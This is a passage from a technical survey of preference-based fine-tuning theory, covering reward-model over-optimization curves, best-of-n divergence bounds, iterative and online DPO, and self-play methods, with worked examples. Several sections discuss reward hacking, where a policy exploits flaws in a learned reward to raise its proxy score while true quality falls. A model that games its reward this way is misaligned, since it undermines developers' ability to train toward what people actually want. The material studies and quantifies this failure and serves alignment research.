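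One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 responses. Among 100, the top response was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model is also flawed, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't capture the gap between labels and what people want.

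Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the gold score rises on average by half of any gain in proxy score, however hard one optimizes. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy leaves the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to errors of this kind.

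### Where to stop

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero, which means a − 2bd = 0 for best-of-n and a − b ln d − b = 0 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b exp(a/b − 1) |
| Share of the peak score at half that distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak score at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |
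| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly as the square of the number of gradient steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The right-hand column can therefore be read in terms of training length. A run half as long as the ideal keeps about 85% of the available gain, and a run twice as long keeps about 61%, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should err toward stopping early.

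Finding the peak is harder outside the synthetic setting because the proxy score doesn't show when the policy has passed it. The developer has to pay for new human judgements during the run or use another measure that the optimizer doesn't see. Some of this cost might be avoidable, because policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that a stopping point found on a small policy could also work for a larger one, though two sizes are weak evidence.

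In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not change the gold score. It only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

More labels helped only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score after a single pass, but making four passes over the original comparisons did not improve it over one pass.

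The formula also gives a prediction for training in rounds, with a new reward model for each. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d (a − b ln d + b ln k)

At the distance where a single round's score would peak, the formula implies that six rounds would score 2.8 times as high. It also implies that the highest achievable score grows in proportion to the number of rounds without limit, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once each round covers too short a distance, but they did not test this.

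### Best-of-n needs no limit

Best-of-n has no gradient steps and nothing has to converge, so one can say exactly what it does at any n. Rank all the reference policy's responses by learned score, and let u be the share of its probability on responses that score no higher than a given one. If no single response has noticeable probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random response. The best of n draws then has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and its KL divergence from the reference is

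∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per response, so compute limits usually keep n too small for the gold score to fall far.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers long treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate for long free-form text and poor for short answers. They also show that best-of-n beats a single draw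 from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, as judged by the reward used for selection.

For *Llama 2*, Meta used rejection sampling, which trains a policy on the outputs of a best-of-n sampler. The bound applies to the sampler but not to the trained policy.

The gain in score for a given divergence also has a ceiling. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that any policy π satisfies

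gain in average score ≤ √(2σ² KL(π ‖ π_ref))

if scores under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The later version by Mroueh and Nitsure keeps this condition. The proof starts from a general inequality, which says that for any t > 0 the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2, and then picks the best t. With somewhat heavier tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to KL. No better training algorithm can break the ceiling, because it depends only on the reference policy and the reward.

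If scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, the largest possible gain in mean learned score at a divergence of 1.84 nats is 1.92, and the KL-regularized optimum reaches it exactly. Taking the best of 16 draws requires no training and gains 1.77 on average at the same divergence, which is 92% of the maximum.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) explains this closeness in the limit where the response length m goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. With n = exp(mδ) samples, for a fixed budget of δ nats per token, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the KL-constrained optimum, divided by m, goes to zero. For a response of 500 tokens, a budget of 0.01 nats per token requires 148 samples, and a budget of 0.1 requires about 5 × 10²¹. Because the theorem divides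 by m, the total divergence could still grow with length, for example as √m.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They also work out when the two methods agree exactly for a single-token response. Best-of-n multiplies the density of a response by n uⁿ⁻¹ and the optimum multiplies it by exp(r̂/β)/Z, so the two coincide only if

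r̂ = c + β(n − 1) ln u

for some constant c. The scores must have a hard maximum at c and an exponential tail below it, which no real reward model has any reason to produce.

Mroueh offers a version for finite n, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. For scores between −M and M, it bounds the divergence between the two methods by √(2π) (M/λ)(exp(2M/λ) − 1)/√n, where λ is the KL weight at which the optimum's KL divergence from the reference model is ln n nats. That divergence can be at most 2M/λ nats, so 2M/λ must be at least ln n. The bound is therefore at least 13 nats at n = 16, and this minimum rises with n. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, however, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000 for random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes.

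### Later tests of the curves

Researchers have found over-optimization in several alignment methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula fits well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, has a similar error, so the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic term. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection among samples. Researchers also still use the gold-model design, for example in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

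Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the achievable gain. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true scores with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method can gain more than

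σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

and they construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of this. A KL budget much above ln(pM) is wasted at best. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data term from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, so 500 times as much data lifts the ceiling by only 37%.

The bound levels off, but Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. In the construction, the proxy score of each response is its expected true score given the comparisons. For any policy that uses only those comparisons, the average proxy score equals the average true score, so raising one raises the other equally. A real reward model, a neural network fitted to a finite dataset, lacks this property. On this account, over-optimization comes from how reward models extrapolate, and scarce data alone would only cause a plateau.

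Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score across values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The √(ln M) and ln M fits are nearly indistinguishable over the range tested, though √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies when labels were noise-free. The trend held even when a third of the labels were flipped.

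These runs used best-of-n or reweighted existing samples, up to a KL of about 8 nats, and none of them trained a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same amount of optimization, and the same is true of over-optimization. A KL budget that suits best-of-n could therefore stop a reinforcement-learning run much too early.

### Accurate rewards and slow training

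So far, a better reward model has meant one closer to the truth. But the result of a fixed-length training run also depends on how fast the policy can learn from the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately, as accuracy and reward variance. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the responses that the current policy writes to a prompt.

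If two equally likely responses have scores that differ by g, the reward variance is g²/4, and the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's log-odds is g/4. If g shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the ranking is still perfect, but the gradient is a hundred times smaller. The change doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

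Their main theorem covers policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, in the idealized case of exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the expected reward on a prompt rises by a given amount is at least of order

V^(−1/3)

This bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. Its hidden constant depends on the size of the reward increase, the KL weight, the response length and the network. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance shrinks the higher derivatives of the objective along with the gradient, so training cannot start slowly and then quickly accelerate.

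A second theorem applies to policies with a separate adjustable number for each response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. The training time needed is then at most of order one over the starting probability of that response, so the bound is no help if the policy almost never writes it.

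In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, for six passes over the prompts. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order. They normalized all rewards to a common scale.

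| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy even raised the true score more than training on the true score itself. The proxy lost this advantage with longer training because the true score levelled off sooner under proxy training and in some cases fell.

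After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from half a dozen reward models, one of them built to be accurate but slow to optimize, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

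High reward variance does not help if the reward model favors the wrong outputs. In a further experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true score, because its accuracy was low. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so a developer cannot determine which one to use from a leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy alone.

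Which reward model looks best also depends on whether the developer limits the number of training steps or the KL divergence from the initial policy. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reach a given true score at a lower KL divergence, even when they take more steps. A developer with only a few hundred steps may do better with the reward model that separates the policy's current responses most clearly, but accuracy matters more when the KL limit is tight and there is enough time to reach it.

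## Repeated preference optimization on fresh samples

DPO on a fixed dataset can go wrong on responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Iterative DPO reduces this problem by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, a reward model or another language model chooses a better and a worse response.
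3. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, sometimes adding the pairs from earlier rounds.

Online DPO is the same procedure with very small rounds. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version in which each round adds a single pair.

The experiments below mostly use a fixed model to label the pairs, which is cheaper than paying people but can repeat the same mistake every round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, call such training offline and use "online" only for runs that collect new labels from people.

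### Keeping or replacing the reference policy

From the second round on, the developer can keep the original reference policy or replace it with the model from the previous round. The two choices have different limits.

If every round keeps the original reference policy, they all have the same ideal solution, the KL-regularized optimum. If the first round's samples covered every response and its training ran to convergence, later rounds would change nothing. Later rounds help in practice because the first round samples only some of the possible responses and stops before convergence.

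With a moving reference, each round starts from where the last one ended. Let π₀ be the starting policy and π_k the policy after k rounds. An exact DPO update makes the change in log-odds between two responses equal to their score difference divided by β:

ln [π_k(A) / π_k(B)] = ln [π_{k−1}(A) / π_{k−1}(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β

Adding up k rounds gives

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β)

When the reference policy is reset to the current policy after each round, as in R1-Zero, three rounds at β = 0.1 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.033. As the number of rounds grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the starting policy can produce.

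Suppose A scores 0.1 points higher than B, the starting policy picks each half the time, and β = 0.1. Each round then multiplies the odds of A by e.

| Rounds | Chance of A, original reference | Chance of A, moving reference | KL(softmax policy ‖ π_k), moving reference | KL(always A ‖ π_k), moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.096 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
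| 3 | 73% | 95% | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 4.1 | 0.00005 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters prefer A. Three rounds are enough to turn this slight preference into a policy that almost always picks A. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference because updates accumulate when the reference moves, so the procedure in effect maximizes the reward without the KL penalty.

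Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, derive the same one-round update but conclude that every round brings the policy closer, in KL divergence, to the softmax policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). The fourth column of the table shows the distance growing instead. The proof assumes that the softmax policy has the highest expected reward, but here it picks A only 52.5% of the time, and the policy after one round already earns more. The inequality does hold if a policy that always picks A replaces the softmax policy.

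A developer can update the reference every round without ending up with a nearly deterministic policy. If N rounds are planned, setting the weight in each to Nβ gives the same policy as one round at β. Xiong and colleagues use a similar sequence of intermediate policies to make rejection sampling practical. When typical responses score one point below the best and β is 0.1, sampling directly from the target distribution accepts about 0.004% of candidates. Approaching the target in 11 stages raises the acceptance rate to more than 37% at each stage.

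These formulas assume that every round converges, but the choice of reference also matters when rounds stop early. A new reference resets the DPO margin to zero, so the margin for a pair with a single label grows quickly again, as it did at the start. At β = 0.1, three rounds of 8.4 time units each would move the log-ratio by 60 nats if the same pair appeared in every round, compared with 31 nats for one uninterrupted run of the same total length.

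The source of the labels matters as much as the choice of reference. In the earlier example, one response in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model to gain 3 extra points. With β = 1, a moving reference and the same reward model throughout, the policy produces this response 0.2% of the time after one round, 4% after two, 45% after three and 94% after four. If people labelled the samples instead, they would see this response in about one sample in 25 by the start of the third round, and their labels would make it less likely again.

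### How many comparisons the regret bounds need

A regret bound limits how much reward a method loses compared with the best policy. Xiong and colleagues prove one for iterative training with the original reference policy, assuming the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and lies between 0 and 1. In each round, one policy maximizes the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. A second policy explores by choosing responses whose estimated reward is most uncertain relative to that of the first policy's responses, without moving too far from the first policy.

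To bring the loss down to ε, the theorem asks for about

d/(γ²ε²)

comparisons per round, where γ depends on the size of the weights. The number of rounds T must satisfy T ≥ d ln T, so it grows somewhat faster than d. With the weight vector's length limited to one, γ is about 0.2. For ε = 0.1 and ten features, this comes to 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons, before hidden constants. With 4,096 features it comes to about 44,000 rounds of 10.6 million. A six-round run would be long enough only for a reward with at most three features.

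The theorem also guarantees only that one of the rounds produces a good policy, and the developer has to use validation data to find it. For neural networks, nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty that the second policy should maximize, so in practice developers use a simpler substitute, such as changing the sampling temperature or taking the best of n samples.

Xie and colleagues show what can happen without deliberate exploration. They consider two responses and any β below about 0.087. For some reference policies, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy that online DPO produces in its first

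½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds falls short of the best regularized objective by at least 1/8. At β = 0.05 this covers only six comparisons. At β = 0.01 it covers 134,000, and at 0.005 about 36 billion. Those last two are the values Meta used for Llama 2, though with a different algorithm.

If the reference model writes the better response once in 268,000 attempts, then 134,000 pairs from it have a 37% chance of missing that response. Labels can't favour the response until it appears in a pair. This theorem applies from the first comparison, unlike most theorems about limits, but it describes a worst case. A reference model that already writes good responses fairly often doesn't have this problem.

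The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, called XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference. It also adds an exploration bonus to the loss:

α Σ ln π(ỹ|x)

The sum runs over the responses ỹ drawn from the reference, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing this term makes those responses less likely, so probability moves to responses that the reference rarely produces. This shift is dangerous on a fixed dataset because there is no check on which responses gain probability, but here the next round samples and labels them.

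The bound for XPO depends on coverability, which is the coverage ratio for the best possible data source instead of the actual one. For two responses it is at most 2, however rarely the reference writes the better one, since an ideal source would write each half the time. Let R be the range of the rewards, V a limit on β times the log-ratio, C the coverability and |Π| the number of policies in the class. After T comparisons, the best of the policies falls short by at most a constant times

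(V + R) e^(2R) √(C ln(|Π|T/δ) ln²T / T)

with probability 1 − δ. With V = R = 1, C = 2, a thousand candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to one, this bound drops below 1 only after about 2.3 million comparisons. No run can lose more than 1 in this setting, since the starting policy is among the candidates. Counting every weight setting of a 7-billion-parameter model raises the requirement to about 5 × 10¹⁶.

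Even in the two-response example, the two theorems together prove an advantage for exploration only when β is below about 0.008. At larger values, XPO's guarantee requires more comparisons than the number at which online DPO might fail.

### How fast the gradient steps converge

The regret bounds assume that each round finds the exact minimum of its loss. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study how many gradient steps this takes and how that number depends on which response pairs the developer samples. They give each response its own adjustable number and assume exact gradients. They define the error as the gap between the true difference in two responses' scores and the difference the policy implies. With scores between 0 and 1, the error starts at no more than 1.

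With uniform sampling, which picks all pairs equally often, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, meaning that each step removes a fixed share of the error. In an example with three responses, uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

Uniform sampling is slow because the logistic curve is steeper for evenly matched pairs, so their errors shrink faster than those of other pairs. Sampling each pair in inverse proportion to the steepness of the curve makes all the first-order errors shrink at the same rate, so one well-chosen step size cancels them all at once. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the previous error, which gives quadratic convergence.

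| Gradient steps | Uniform sampling | Sampling guided by the true reward | Sampling guided by the policy's implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

These bounds become informative after one step. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.20 in the score still means an error of 2 nats in the log-ratio, so the difference after three steps matters. But nobody can list all of a language model's responses, let alone sample them uniformly, and nobody has its exact gradient. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the guided samplers bring the typical error down to 14 times the noise level if the noise is below 1/576, but they prove no rate for uniform sampling.

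Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) never assume exact gradients in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. They study SAIL, an online method from 2024 that draws new responses at every gradient step, so each round is one step. They assume a policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network.

The first theorem guarantees that SAIL's objective has a single well-behaved peak, but only near the starting point. Within this region, the preference rate implied by the policy can't exceed about 59% for any pair. Subtracting a second penalty, γ KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the policy stops writing what the reference writes, extends the region. With a large enough γ, the objective is well behaved on the whole allowed set of weights. The penalty also shifts the optimum, and the resulting loss is bounded by a term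 that grows with γ².

The convergence rate depends on L/μ, the ratio between upper and lower limits on the curvature of the objective. As printed, the bound multiplies the initial gap by the following factor at each step, where η is the step size:

(L/μ)(1 − 2ημ + η²L²)

Even at the best step size, this factor is below 1 only if L/μ is less than about 1.62. At L/μ = 1.5, the bound falls to 1% of its starting value, plus a noise term, in 26 steps. At L/μ = 2, it grows by half at every step. A standard bound for gradient ascent shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/L per step at any ratio, so this limit on L/μ probably comes from the derivation rather than the method. At a ratio of 100, the standard bound would still need about 460 steps to fall to 1%.

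A separate theorem bounds the average squared gradient without that restriction. Under this bound, reducing the average to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, or about 10,000 for ε = 0.01 if the hidden constants are one.

### Results round by round

Two of these groups trained language models for three rounds and published results for more than just the final round. Xie and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, used 20,000 prompts per round, and kept the original reference model throughout. Shi and colleagues compared samplers on two sets of prompts, repeated the later rounds with three random seeds, and measured win rates with the same reward model that labelled the training pairs.

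| Test | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Iterative DPO | 9.1% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| | XPO | 9.1% | 22.1% | 24.7% | 29.4% |
| Xie and colleagues, GSM8K school mathematics | Iterative DPO | 73.5% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| | XPO | 73.5% | 76.6% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, Safe-RLHF win rate | Samples from the reference | – | – | 70.4% | 73.3% |
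| | Samples from the current policy | – | – | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| | Guided sampler | – | – | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, Iterative-Prompt win rate | Samples from the reference | – | – | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| | Samples from the current policy | – | – | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| | Guided sampler | – | – | 77.7% | 84.4% |

More than three quarters of iterative DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, came in the first round. The mathematics score rose in the first round, then fell slightly below where it started. A developer who looked only at the chat score would have continued training while mathematics got worse.

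XPO finished two points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, but Xie and colleagues warn that scores on the chat tests can differ by three or four points between runs, so there is little evidence that the exploration bonus helped there. Other researchers trained a model from the same starting point, using the best and worst of eight responses as each pair, and it scored 31.7%. It needed four times as many samples as XPO and did worse on a second chat test.

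After three rounds, training on the current policy's samples beat training on the reference's samples by about five points on both sets of prompts. The theory doesn't predict this gap, because Shi and colleagues classify both methods as uniform sampling, with the same linear convergence rate. The theory does predict a large advantage for the guided sampler over sampling from the current policy, but the measured advantage was 2.4 points on one set and 0.9 on the other, where results varied by about as much between seeds. The advantage may be small because each round already contains enough gradient steps that faster convergence adds little.

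Wu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from online training alone. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the dataset's chosen response. Across four combinations of model and dataset, SAIL's win rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher than offline DPO's. Adding the second KL penalty raised the win rate by another 2 to 15 points. On the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, the penalty raised the win rate from 15% to 30% but slightly worsened the average GPT-4 score, because SAIL without the penalty tied with the dataset far more often.

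### Why fresh samples help

It is somewhat surprising that online training helps when a reward model supplies the labels. The reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO could have used directly, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same set of solutions if reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences, that set contains the ideal solutions, and training finds the exact optimum.

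The paper then tests this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts. The offline and online versions used the same starting model, human comparisons, DPO loss and number of gradient steps. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
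|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

In the cleanest comparison, online DPO from the starting model scores about six points higher than one offline pass at both sizes. Offline DPO followed by online DPO also beats two offline passes, by seven points, but the online stage used the offline model as its new reference, so part of the gain may come from changing the reference. In both comparisons, the online pairs were extremes chosen from 25 samples, which may make them easier to learn from.

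*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers six explanations and finds evidence against five of them, including better regularization and easier optimization. The sixth is the generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Most people can check a sudoku solution in a minute or two but need much longer to find one. Similarly, a rule for recognizing a good summary may be simpler than a rule for writing one.

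On this account, a neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when it is large enough to represent both. The reward model therefore learns a fairly simple rule from the limited comparisons. The online stage then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO searches among all policies. With unlimited comparisons, both would find the same solution, so the advantage exists only when comparisons are limited, and a theorem about the limit would not show it.

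The account has some support. When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy worked nearly as well as one of the same size, and a larger one didn't help. The account also predicts that online training should stop helping where checking is no easier than writing, and two experiments tested this. On two-word summaries, online training after DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other experiment scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary that the model never saw, so judging a summary required knowing the answer. Online training changed this score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

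Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers them better and fresh samples add less. With a hidden reference summary, the reward model may be too inaccurate to give useful labels. A better test would use long tasks with reliable checkers, such as multi-step agent tasks, where *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts a larger online advantage.

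## Self-play toward a Nash equilibrium

Iterative DPO relies on Bradley–Terry scores, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. Several self-play methods drop the scores and train the policy in a game against itself. Their theorems guarantee a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, but most of these guarantees apply only after far more rounds than developers run.

### The preference game

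*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and three groups of raters. Suppose 35% of raters always choose A over B, 35% always choose B over C, and 30% always choose C over A, and each rater chooses at random on the other two pairs. Then A beats B in 67.5% of comparisons, B beats C in 67.5%, and C beats A in 65%.

A reward model trained on these comparisons gives A the highest score, so a policy that maximizes the score always answers A, even though raters usually prefer C to A. If the third group grows to 37% and the others shrink to 31.5% each, the policy always answers C instead.

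In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt and a rater picks the winner. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π wins. A policy is a Nash equilibrium if no other policy wins more than half the time against it. In the example, the equilibrium policy answers A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%, and every response wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture. When the third group grows to 37%, these shares change by at most 7 points, to 31.5%, 37% and 31.5%.

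The duality gap compares a policy with its strongest challenger:

gap(π) = 2 · max P(π′ ≻ π) − 1

The maximum runs over all policies π′. A policy that always answers A loses to C 65% of the time, so its gap is 0.30. The gap reaches 1 if some challenger wins every time.

In practice the rater is usually another language model. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent such a judge is by looking for cycles among one 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 100 held-out prompts. Cycles were common once they compared enough responses per prompt. Asking the judge about each checklist item separately, instead of for one overall verdict, reduced the cycles but did not remove them.

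Some of these cycles may come from noise in the judge rather than disagreement among people. In that case, an equilibrium of the judge's preferences is a compromise between the judge's errors.

### Why the average converges and the last policy circles

The basic algorithm is the multiplicative-weights update. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

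π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

The step size η sets how strongly one round reacts to a difference in win rates.

In the most extreme cycle, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If the starting policy gives A 50%, B 30% and C 20%, then A wins 55% of its comparisons against this policy, B wins 35% and C wins 60%. With η = 0.5, the next policy gives A 51.2%, B 27.8% and C 21.0%.

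As C becomes more common, B starts to win more, then A, and so on around the cycle, and the policy never settles. The average win rate under the current policy is always one half, and so is the equilibrium's win rate against it. Because both win rates are one half and the exponential is convex, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy can't fall in any round. Near the equilibrium, with η = 0.5, the distance grows by about 1% per round and a full loop takes about 44 rounds.

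The average policy approximates the equilibrium because the policy loops around it. Over many rounds, the times when the policy gives too much probability to A balance the times when it gives too little. A smaller η makes the loop widen more slowly, but each loop then takes more rounds. Three rounds at η = 0.5 cover only about 7% of a loop, which is too little for these errors to balance.

A very large η makes the policy switch abruptly between answers. From the same start with η = 1,000 and exact updates, the policy would always answer C after the first round of training, and always answer B after the second and third. Each of these policies has a gap of 1.

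### SPPO's theorem after three rounds

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a training method called SPPO on this update. They prove that the average policy over T rounds has a gap of O(1/√T) if the model class can represent every update exactly and η is proportional to 1/√T.

Wu and colleagues leave the constant open, but the standard analysis of multiplicative weights supplies one. Let D be the KL divergence from the starting policy to the strongest challenger. Then

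gap ≤ 2D/(ηT) + η/4

The best choice is η = √(8D/T), which gives a gap of at most 2√(D/(2T)). A challenger that always gives one particular response has D = 5 if the starting model writes that response about once in 150 attempts. If the response is a specific paragraph, D = 100 is more realistic.

| Rounds T | Best η for D = 5 | Bound on the gap, D = 5 | Bound on the gap, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
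| 3 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

No policy has a gap above 1, so the bound is vacuous for the first 2D rounds. Even with the nearby challenger, it is vacuous for a three-round run and takes 1,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

Wu and colleagues also used a different η in their experiments, setting it to 1,000, about 270 times the value that suits three rounds and D = 5. With that value, the inequality in their proof gives a bound of at least 0.999 for any number of rounds. They also kept the last model instead of the average.

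An exact update at η = 1,000 is out of reach for a language model anyway. SPPO trains with a squared loss on the log-ratio between the new and old policies:

( ln [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − η (P̂(y) − ½) )²

P̂(y) is the response's estimated win rate among five samples, including a tie with itself. A response that beats the other four has a win rate of 90%, so the training target is to raise its log-probability by 400 nats. If its log-probability starts at −100, it can rise by at most 100 nats, because a log-probability can't exceed 0.

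The ½ in the loss is another approximation. The exact update subtracts a normalizing constant, ln Z, which SPPO replaces with η/2. Wu and colleagues show that this replacement is correct when preferences are random coin flips and there are many samples. If the responses have a strict order, ln Z is close to η, so at η = 1,000 the replacement is off by nearly 500 nats.

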